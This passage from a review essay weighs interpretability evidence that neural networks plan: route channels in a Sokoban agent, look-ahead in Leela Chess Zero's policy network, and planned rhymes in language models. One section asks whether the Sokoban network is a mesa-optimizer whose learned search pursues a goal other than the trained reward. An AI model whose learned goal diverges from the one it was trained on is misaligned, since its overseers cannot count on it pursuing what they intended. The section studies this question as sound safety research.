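where $a$ is the channel's activity and $w_f$ and $w_b$ are the positive weights of the forward and backward kernels. If a box and a target are ten squares apart in a straight corridor, pieces growing from both ends meet after about five rounds instead of ten. This is called bidirectional search, and Bush and colleagues had already suspected it from watching decoded routes grow. Weaker kernels pass activity between channels for different directions so that a route can turn. Since the straight kernels are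 stronger, routes tend to turn only when they can't go straight on.

Walls, boxes and targets stop the extension by adding negative values at their squares. The same kernels then erase routes that lead to dead ends. If a wall makes $a(x+1)$ strongly negative, the term $w_b\,a(x+1)$ reduces the activity at $x$. Once $a(x)$ is negative too, it reduces the activity at $x-1$ in the next round. The negative values move back along the route in this way, and a different direction can take over at an earlier junction.

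Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by making the negative values at a wall positive. In one large level, the unedited network abandoned a dead end and found the correct route, but after the edit its decoded route went through the wall. They then repeated the edit across 512 levels, at moments when a piece of route had suddenly lost more than half its activity next to a negative square. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because those channels also turn negative for other reasons, including competition between routes.

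In the last stage, the short-term channels for different directions compete at each square, inhibiting one another until the strongest wins. In a level with two equally good routes, one soon suppressed the other, but when the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the second crossing in a long-term channel until the first is over.

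The shortest route usually wins because it is the first to connect. To separate length from timing, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares left to complete. The network picked the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it picked the shorter one. So the network doesn't seem to compare the lengths of its routes.

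The account also explains a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where the activity in the path channels fades as the route gets longer. The original network fails on a zigzag level once the board is larger than 15 by 15, but after the researchers multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2, it solved versions up to 25 by 25. It is encouraging that they could repair the failure by strengthening the part they think caused it. The repair has a limit, because stronger scaling could make the activity chaotic.

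This is the most detailed evidence in either study that the network evaluates its routes. The kernels reflect where a push would take a box, and routes that run into walls lose support. But the evaluation the researchers have found mostly concerns whether a route is passable and connects to a target. It doesn't fully explain how the network avoids sealing off a corridor it will need later.

Most of this analysis concerns one network. The researchers used an automatic method to look at four others trained from different random starting points and found similar path channels and extension kernels. Most of these four networks also showed the same pattern of competition. The researchers did not repeat the full set of interventions on the four.

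### Moving the walls but not the targets

For the goal shift test, the closest experiments are in the appendices of Bush and colleagues' paper. They changed hand-made levels in four ways and displayed five examples of each:

| Change to the level | Effect on the decoded box routes |
| --- | --- |
| A new wall blocks a planned route after the first step | A way round appears in all five |
| A wall disappears and opens a better route | The new route appears in three, the old one stays in two |
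| The level has five or six boxes and targets instead of four | Routes connect boxes to targets |
| The agent is missing from the board | Routes still form, but sometimes vanish later |

The new walls are the most informative change because they appear during the episode. The trained network has no chance to practise, so it must work out the detour from what it now observes, whereas Widloski and Foster's rats could practise on each new layout. The levels without an agent are also interesting, because the routes there can't be a by-product of choosing the agent's next step.

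The two missed shortcuts show that an existing route can persist when a better one opens. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching. This fits the later finding about competition between routes, since an established route could suppress a new one before it connects. Missing a shortcut doesn't rule out planning, since a person who has planned a way home may also fail to notice that a closed road has reopened.

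But these are selected examples, with no success rate over a larger sample, and they change the terrain instead of the goal. Neither Bush and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues report moving a target mid-episode and measuring the effect on the route and the behaviour. Both networks solve new levels with targets in new places, which rules out a fixed habit of going to one location, but the walls and boxes in those levels are in new places too.

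The Sokoban networks therefore meet the goal shift test only in part. The missing experiment would be easy to run. Since the network reads the board again at every tick, moving the target should start a new route at the new location and remove support for the old route at the old one. But the old route might persist, as it did in the two levels with missed shortcuts. The network runs three ticks per move, so researchers could check whether the route changes before the preferred action does.

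### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the route affects behaviour by implanting a different one. They built two sets of levels in which a short and a long route led to the same result. In one set, the routes took the agent to the area with the boxes, and in the other, they took a box to a target. Without this intervention, the agent chose the short route.

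To change this, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" along the short way and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long way. They added the "never" vector at every step, but stopped adding the direction vector once the agent or box had passed the start of the long way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent.

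| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Each row covers 200 levels, but these are only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions.

The random vectors sometimes did surprisingly well. For the agent's path at layer 3, their average success rate was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 across five sets of vectors, which is possible only if at least one set succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. One likely reason is that any strong disturbance along the short way can make it unusable, so the agent goes the other way. Bush and colleagues found that the interventions worked less well without the "never" vectors, and that the drop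 was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Some of the success with the agent's path therefore comes from closing the short way.

The layer 3 result for boxes (80.6%, against 4.1% for random disturbances) is more convincing, because random disturbances almost never had the desired effect and the agent had to get into position and push a box along a route it would normally avoid.

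The most interesting intervention tried to correct the agent's mistakes. The researchers used 200 levels similar to the corridor levels above, all of which the agent fails without extra thinking time. In one version, they marked the target at the corridor's entrance as a square that the agent would later step onto, but didn't edit the planned movement of the nearby box. If the network uses its route, it should avoid pushing the box onto that target, because the agent needs to walk through that square. Intervening at the second layer was highly successful in getting the agent to solve these levels.

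This experiment meets two requirements from the previous section. An implanted route corrected the agent's mistakes, and an edit about a later step changed an earlier one. That is hard to explain if the network uses only the arrow at the agent's own square. But the effect depended on the layer. Marking the box's new direction instead worked no better than random vectors at the second layer, but much better at the third.

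Bush and colleagues also used similar methods to steer two DRCs with different numbers of layers and ticks, and a feedforward network with 24 blocks. The feedforward results are preliminary, but they suggest that the findings don't depend entirely on the DRC's repeated ticks.

### Does the agent need its path channels?

To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous value of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the previous observation. This removes what the channels had stored over several steps but keeps what the network can quickly recompute.

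Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. The researchers describe these figures as percentage drops relative to the original network, so if that network solved 80% of the levels, a 57.6% drop would leave it solving about 34%.

The random subset is a good control because it shows that the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference. But the comparison can understate the importance of the other channels. Several of them represent the next move, which the network recomputes at each step, so the loss of their memory has little effect. The 10.5% figure therefore shows that the network needs little long-term memory in these channels, but it doesn't show that the network could do without them.

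The experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage is specific to routes. Even a small increase in errors per move adds up over a long level, and the study doesn't report separate effects for easy next moves and moves that require foresight.

The network still solved many levels after the ablation, perhaps by rebuilding its route from the board at each step or by using another method. The ablation is good evidence that the network needs to store something in the path channels to perform well, but it never removed the route completely.

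### From the route to the next move

A reader of the decoded route is easier to identify in the DRC than in the brain, because researchers can trace the network's connections. The network forms the routes for the boxes first. Channels for the agent's movement then copy these routes, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. Other kernels extend the agent's path to reach the box.

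Four more channels, one per direction, then extract the next move by combining the agent and box channels so that, in effect, only the arrow at the agent's current square remains. A pooling step spreads this result across the board into another four channels, which the output layer turns into an action.

To test the chain, Taufeeque and colleagues edited each group of channels at 10,000 moments in ordinary levels and measured how often the agent then made an alternative move they chose.

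| What the researchers edited | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Next move, after pooling | 99.7 |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Probe vectors for boxes | 82.5 |
| Probe vectors for the agent | 20.7 |

The two highest scores come from channels that contain only the next move, so they show that the researchers found the last step before the action, but they aren't evidence about a route. The scores for the path channels matter more because they show that activity representing the route strongly affects the action. The agent channels score lower because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also included cases where it is.

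These percentages measure something different from Bush and colleagues' success rates, although they look similar. Taufeeque and colleagues changed one move in an ordinary level. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits over an episode, in levels they had designed with two routes, and counted a success only when the agent finished by the longer route. The teams also used different networks and edited different activations, one the hidden state and the other the cell state. The figures of 98.8% and 53.2% therefore don't show that the probes gave better control over the agent's path than the channels did.

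The single-move scores and the traced connections show how the route reaches the action, and the experiments over whole levels show that its later parts affect the agent's behavior. Neither study replaced the route for the action output alone while leaving it intact for the reward estimate, which would have been the cleanest version of the reading test. But the results rule out the possibility, raised at the start of this report, that only the reward estimate uses the route, because such a route could not have steered the agent.

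### Were the earlier probes only predictive?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". In their account, a probe gives weight to every channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the route. So when researchers add the probe's vector to the activations, part of the edit goes into channels that don't affect the network's choice.

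The explanation is plausible, but their heading overstates the case. The two methods hardly differ for boxes, where the probe vectors succeeded 82.5% of the time and the path channels 86.3%, with uncertainties of 2.5 and 2.1 points. The path channels have a clear advantage only for the agent's movement, where they succeeded 53.2% of the time against 20.7% for the probe vectors. Bush and colleagues' steering would also have failed if their probes had found nothing causal. A fairer conclusion is that the probes found the causal representation mixed with other things.

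A more important advantage of the path channels is that they can be followed through the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues did this to discover how the route grows, competes and reaches the output. A probe shows only that the route is present somewhere in a square's 32 activations.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

A *mesa-optimizer* is a learned system that itself optimizes for a goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 because such a system's goal might differ from the one it was trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their DRC settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

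The network's search seems to aim for something different from what the network was rewarded for. In training, each step reduced the network's reward by 0.1, so shorter solutions earned more. The path channels don't appear to represent this penalty. The network tends to pick short routes because they connect first, but the experiment with the 13-square and 7-square routes showed that it can be made to prefer a long one.

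Whether this counts as optimizing depends on how strictly we define the term. The network constructs possible routes, rejects those that fail and settles on one that connects a box to a target. If that is enough, the claim that it optimizes is well supported. The evidence is weaker if an optimizer must represent a goal separately from the procedure that pursues it. The preference for targets seems to be partly built into the kernels that start routes there, and none of these studies shows that editing a representation of the goal redirects the whole search.

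The researchers also acknowledge that the search they describe doesn't yet explain all of the network's choices. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change which plan the network selects, even when the new plan is no better. A search can be biased or inefficient, so this doesn't refute their claim. "A learned search for routes" describes the findings more precisely than "mesa-optimizer" and depends less on a disputed definition.

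### Can AI agents rediscover the result?

Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026) tested automated research on the same network design. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. The teams worked in Station, a simulated research community in which agents choose their own experiments and publish papers for one another. The teams had no internet access and did not receive Bush and colleagues' findings, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 items.

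Over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 items on average. They did best on the probing results and less well on how plans form and on interventions. They didn't discover that the network plans in both directions.

This adds only a little independent evidence. The question and the experimental setup came from Bush and colleagues' paper, and Stephen Chung is an author of both papers. A language model graded the agents' reports on whether they contained similar findings with supporting evidence, which measures the agents' research ability more than it tests whether the findings are true. The 2025 paper may also have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models. Memorization alone probably doesn't explain the score, though, because another automated system using the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the items.

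The probing results seem easy to reproduce for someone who starts with the same materials. The agents' failure to find bidirectional search is weak evidence against it, since Taufeeque and colleagues found its mechanism in the weights of a different network. Their analysis is much stronger independent support for Bush and colleagues' findings than the Station runs.

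## Does the chess network's look-ahead pass the tests?

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. In normal play it combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. The network's policy output gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search towards promising moves. Its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position the search reaches. The engine then plays the move the search visited most often.

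*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network's policy output with the external search switched off, because that search is not evidence of planning inside the network. The network takes a position, passes it once through 15 layers and outputs move probabilities. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

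An earlier Leela network played games against itself using search, and the new network's policy output learned to reproduce how that search had divided its visits among the possible moves. This training would reward look-ahead, because the search results depend on future positions, but it would also reward a cached policy that recognizes patterns which usually come before a win.

Leela is a transformer, like most language models. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, rather than the words or parts of words that a language model uses. Each square has its own 768 activations, and attention heads move information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The squares of a future move are therefore a natural place to look for information about that move.

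Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela carries no activations over from one move to the next. The original version's input includes the seven previous positions as well as the current one, but no stored plans. Jenner and colleagues retrained their copy to ignore the previous positions, so that they could alter a board without inventing a history for it. In both versions, the network has to compute any plan again at the next move. A plan doesn't have to last to count as one, but researchers can't edit Leela's plan once and watch the network follow it for the rest of the game.

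### Puzzles with one good line

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning move and comes with its *principal variation*, the best line of play for both sides. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

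The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves, that a much smaller network finds hard, and in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. The selection is reasonable because they claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but their results can't show how often it does so in ordinary play.

The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player just moved to, usually to capture the piece there. Most of the effects below are considerably weaker in the other 17%.

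### Decoding the third move

To find out whether the network represents the third move before it plays the first, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that compares pairs of squares:

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the squares where the first and third moves land, $h_y$ is the vector of activations at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The softmax turns the scores of the 64 squares into probabilities that add up to 1. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe scores every square against it and predicts that the third move lands on the square with the highest score.

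After layer 12, the probe found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. This result is better than the Sokoban result in one respect, because the decoded square belongs to a particular move in the sequence. The Sokoban arrows mostly showed where boxes would go, but not when.

The random network is a useful control, but it doesn't replace an observation baseline trained on the raw board. The probe is also fairly large, with about 49,000 weights in the matrices $U$ and $V$, compared with 160 in the small Sokoban probe. It therefore has more capacity to compute part of the answer itself. Its accuracy mostly rises from layer to layer, which is some reassurance because it suggests that the network is gradually building up the information.

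In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) trained similar probes for more distant moves. Accuracy fell with distance, and by the seventh move it was only slightly higher than on a random network. The probes could also decode the opponent's replies, although the fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth.

For the prediction test, these probes can't show whether Leela represents the moves it will play or just the correct ones. Their labels came from the principal variation, not from games that Leela went on to play. In the 22,500 puzzles, the principal variation matches what Leela would play as long as the opponent makes the expected reply, because the researchers kept only puzzles in which Leela gives each of the player's correct moves at least 50% probability when it reaches that move. As in the ring maze, only the agent's mistakes could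 distinguish these possibilities, and this dataset contains none.

### Altering the board instead of the goal

The goal shift test is hard to apply to chess because the goal is always checkmate. Researchers could invent a variant with a different goal, but nothing in Leela's input would indicate that the rules had changed, so a failure to adapt would be weak evidence against planning.

The nearest substitute is to alter the board so that a different move is best. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept the changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network. Such a change matters to a player who calculates the line, but a player who judges the position by its general look can easily miss it.

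The researchers selected the altered boards because Leela's move changed on them, so that change isn't evidence of planning. They used the boards as a source of activations for patching and not to check whether a newly decoded line matched Leela's new move. That check would be closer to a goal shift test, but it would need altered boards that have a clear best line of their own. Altering a board may often spoil the old move without creating a good new one.

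Moving the opponent's king would be more like moving the target in the maze, because the king is what the player has to trap. But the king also blocks lines, protects pieces and attacks neighbouring squares, so moving it would also be like moving some of the walls.

The puzzles show that Leela can handle unfamiliar positions. They come from games between people, whereas Leela learned from games the engine played against itself, so it is unlikely to have memorized many of the solutions. But it could still be using a cached policy that applies general patterns to the board, so the second test remains largely undone for Leela.

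### What a drop of 1.88 means

The altered boards are more informative about whether Leela uses the third move. Jenner and colleagues patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the winning move. Unsurprisingly, the square where the boards differed mattered most in the early layers, and the first move's target square, where the network reads off that move's score, mattered most in the last layers. In the layers between, the most important square was often the third move's target.

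The researchers measured these effects in log odds. If the network gives a move probability $p$, its log odds are

$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55.

Suppose the winning move starts with a probability of 50%. Its odds are 1 to 1, and its log odds are $\ln 1=0$. After the patch, the log odds are −1.88, so

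$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{1.88}}\approx\frac{1}{1+6.55}\approx 0.13$$

In other words, the patch divides the odds by about 6.55, whatever they were to begin with. The effect on the probability depends a great deal on the starting point:

| Probability before patching | After a drop of 0.55 | After a drop of 1.88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 37% | 13% |
| 90% | 84% | 58% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% |

Leela gives the winning move a probability of at least 50% in every puzzle in the set, so the average drop of 1.88 would leave it at 13% or more. If Leela gave the move more than about 87%, the same drop would leave it above 50%, and Leela would still play it. The patching result is therefore strong evidence that the square matters to the choice, but it doesn't show that Leela usually fails without that square.

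Patching also replaces everything the network stores at the square. In the example, the activations at h4 may encode the rook's future move, but also which pieces attack h4 now and whether the black king could be checked from there. This resembles the case of the agent in the ring maze whose position was stored with its route. However, replacing all of a square's activations is less likely to switch on a dormant pathway than replacing a single chosen direction.

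Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect at the target of the second move, the opponent's reply, when it was a separate square, and Cruz found none for distinct second or fourth moves. This is odd, because an agent that traced the line step by step should need the second move to get from the first to the third. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Whatever the reason, nobody has shown that the network uses the opponent's moves in the decoded route.

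Cruz also found that the effects depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect when the fourth move, made by the opponent, landed on the same square as the player's third move and the fifth went elsewhere. It had hardly any effect when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. The seventh move's effect was small in most puzzle types. Cruz's phrase "up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes the furthest look-ahead detected, not the normal range.

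### How the third move reaches the first

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that could read the decoded route. When they patched the output of each attention head in turn, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer (L12H12) stood out. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every pair of squares, which control how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 connected the target squares of the third and first moves.

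When the researchers set only this entry to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had much less effect. The whole network has about 1.5 million such entries. In the example, the entry carries information from h4, where the rook will give checkmate, to g6, where the output layer scores the knight move. Zeroing it is close to the experiment of cutting one connection between a route and the action, although Leela's value output also uses the activations at g6.

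The result doesn't extend to every puzzle. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing this one. Cruz found that L12H12 is especially important in lines that end in checkmate, and that another head, L12H17, plays a similar role in longer lines without checkmate. In some types of three-move puzzle, no single head stands out. So the reader is well established for some sacrifices but mostly unknown in other puzzles.

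Jenner and colleagues found other heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether these heads help the network work out the consequences of the third move, they blocked information flowing out of that move's target square in the heads for the piece making the move. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to the squares a rook there could attack. The researchers left the connection back to the rook's current square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself.

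The puzzles tested all had lines longer than three moves, and in 60% of them the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence that Leela evaluates part of the route by its consequences, because the effect depends on which piece will later be on the square.

None of these experiments tests whether implanting a different third move makes Leela switch to the first move that leads to it. Patching from an altered board can remove support for the right line, but that is a weaker result than steering the Sokoban agent onto a route the experimenters chose.

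### Does the network compare two lines?

Jenner and colleagues followed one line per puzzle, so their results can't show whether Leela compares that line with others. To test this, Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each move had to lead to a clear continuation, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these conditions.

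Cruz then patched the third move's target in one line. This often made Leela more likely to pick the first move of the other line, as one would expect if the patch lowered the network's evaluation of that line. L12H12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

This shows that future moves in both lines can affect the choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. Move probabilities must add up to 1, so if patching lowers the score of one of two likely moves, the other automatically becomes more likely. Leela could score each first move independently, with the scores compared only at the output. That might still count as evaluating two plans, but it involves less than a search that abandons one line because it has found a better one. The four groups that Cruz displays are also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

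Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The results depend on puzzle type, which fits pattern matching. But head L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or later in the line, which suggests something more general. A network that had learned a separate rule for each distance wouldn't have to use the same head for all of them.

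### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek supply the mistakes missing from the earlier dataset. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives the move Leela would play if its later layers contributed nothing.

In many puzzles, the right move was the most likely one at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. After filtering for difficulty much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board, so in the forgotten puzzles the network can play the rest of the line even though it doesn't choose the first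 move.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of them. Nearly half the solutions end in checkmate.

Finding the right move at a middle layer doesn't prove that look-ahead put it there. In a tournament between layers, the readout from layer 10 earned a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the full network, and the early and middle layers favor aggressive moves. A preference for sacrifices will produce the right answer to some sacrifice puzzles without any look-ahead.

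Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. A probe decoded the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way, patching the third move's target square had an effect above the 95th percentile for patching a random square.

To test whether the middle-layer solution depended on look-ahead, they took 2,068 of these puzzles in which the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single L12H12 entry displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in that head. Also cutting the matching entry in a second head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%. As a control for the double cut, they cut the most active other entry in each head, which displaced the right move in 7.5%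 of cases.

Look-ahead clearly contributes to many of the solutions that Leela later drops, and the second head acts partly as a backup for the first. The researchers note that these percentages are lower bounds, because information can reach the first move's square in other ways. The percentages don't show how many of the dropped solutions the middle layers find by look-ahead and how many they find by favoring aggressive moves.

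### What pushes the solution out

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it.

To find out what the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures of king safety, threats and other features from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with a hand-written evaluation. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how much a move from its readout would change a feature on average:

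$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability the layer's readout gives move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the feature. Suppose a quiet move improves the safety of the player's king by 20 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 40. If a layer gives the quiet move 25% and the sacrifice 75%, the average change is −25. If a layer reverses these probabilities, the average is +5. In ordinary positions, Leela's later layers shifted towards protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

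The researchers then steered the network the other way by subtracting a direction in the activations from every square at the second-last layer. This direction makes the final output give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of the edit using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, then tested it on the forgotten puzzles outside that set. With the edit, Leela solved 71.7% of them.

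This supports the idea that a preference for safe play outweighs the look-ahead, but the edit was not very selective. The subtracted vector was half as long as the average activation vector at that layer. In the general set, the edit also enabled Leela to solve 34.4% of the puzzles it had not solved at *any* layer, so it can't have worked only by uncovering solutions that were already there. In nearly all forgotten puzzles, the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and pushing Leela towards such moves would help by itself. Sandmann and colleagues found that this explains only part of the effect, and random vectors helped much less. A sharper test would be to steer the network and cut the look-ahead entries at the same time. If Leela still solved as many puzzles, the steering would not be restoring the influence of look-ahead.

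Leela's preference for safe play on the forgotten puzzles does not seem to be copied from the search that produced its training data. When the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The preference probably developed because safe play is usually correct in ordinary games, and then carried over to positions where it isn't.

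Leela's value output gives mixed evidence that the network has found the win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after Leela's own choice. But before either move is played, its average estimate of the chance of winning is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. One might expect a higher figure if look-ahead had fully worked out the win. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value output predicts how games turn out under Leela's kind of play, so a win that Leela is unlikely to play for adds little to the estimate. That explanation is plausible and fits the figures, but so would a look-ahead that supports the right move without establishing that it wins.

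### What forgotten puzzles do to the first test

On forgotten puzzles, the decoded route often shows the solution while Leela plays a different move. Leela would fail the prediction test here if a researcher only compared routes with moves, and the researcher might conclude that the route has no effect on its behaviour.

A route can still influence Leela when Leela plays a different move. In one forgotten puzzle, Leela gave the right move a probability of 5.8%, and cutting the L12H12 entry lowered it to 1.0%, so the route was raising the probability of its own first move, but not by enough. A mismatch between route and behaviour can therefore mean that the agent ignores the route or that something else outweighs the route's influence. Measuring the probabilities of moves, and not only which move ranks first, can distinguish these cases.

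This weakens the case for requiring the first test, but it shouldn't be used to excuse every failed prediction. In the similar case of rats, Gillespie et al. knew of no evidence that other brain areas reject some of the replayed routes. For Leela, however, researchers have found roughly where the network overrides the solution, shown that the route still affects the output, and reversed most of the mistakes by weakening the process they suspect of overriding it.

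Whether the route in a forgotten puzzle is a plan depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The route represents future moves and seems to affect how the network scores the first one, but Leela doesn't follow it. The case for a plan is stronger in the solved puzzles, where the same mechanism helps produce the move Leela plays.

A further experiment could test whether Leela also looks ahead along the line it plays. Sandmann and colleagues gave their probe the first move of the solution and trained it to find the third. Researchers could instead start from Leela's quiet move, let the network continue the game against the best reply, and train a probe to find the third move it makes. If that move can be decoded and also affects the choice, the network is comparing two lines and picking the wrong one. If not, the quiet move probably comes from a cached preference that needs no look-ahead.

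## Do language models that settle on a later word in advance pass the same tests?

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Its attention heads can draw on the activations at every earlier token, so what it computes at the end of one line of verse is still available while it writes the next. Leela must recompute any plan at each move, but a language model could form a plan once and use it for a whole line.

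Rhyming couplets are a convenient place to look for such a plan because the second line must end in a rhyme, and the words before the rhyme have to lead up to it. A model could write most of the line before looking for a rhyme that fits, or pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

### A rabbit at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." To trace how the model produced this line, the researchers approximated part of it with a second network built from 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

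The researchers then changed these features in the real model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, which gave no reason to expect the injected word. The model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. With "green" injected after a first line ending in "fall", it wrote "And all the world is wet and green." The line no longer rhymes, but its earlier words lead naturally to "green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of edit had no effect at any token other than the line break.

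The trace also suggests how the ending affects earlier words. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like", three words before the end.

This is good evidence that one model sometimes picks an ending in advance, but it doesn't show how often. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at, and their tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

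### Turning the example into criteria

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers need causal evidence before they call something planning. If a model always writes "0, 2, 4, 6", a probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning. They therefore require that a representation of a later word cause the model both to write that word (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that make it fit (*backward planning*). Given "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", but that wouldn't be backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

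Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned similar criteria into a procedure in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Each of their features has a direction in the model's activations, and applying the model's output step to this direction scores every token in the vocabulary. A feature counts as encoding a future token if the model later writes one of the feature's top-scoring tokens. The researchers then subtract a multiple of the direction from the activations at an early position and let the model continue. They count the case as planning only if this edit removes the future token from the text and changes both the next token and at least one token between it and the future token.

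Testing every feature at every position would take about four million trials per prompt, so the researchers start with 20,000 to 30,000 features that together account for most of the model's prediction of the next token. They keep those that encode a later token, group the ones that encode the same token, and suppress each group at once. If a group passes, they search backwards for the earliest position where suppressing it works. If suppression works only immediately before the future token, they label the case improvisation. They don't classify cases where the token is already in the prompt or the edit produces nonsense.

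They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no features met both criteria, so it seems to have improvised the rhyme. On 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the procedure found planning in 13, improvisation in 11, and neither in the other 36. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one task, it had features for the correct next part of a formula and for a wrong alternative, and suppressing the features for the wrong alternative led it to the correct answer.

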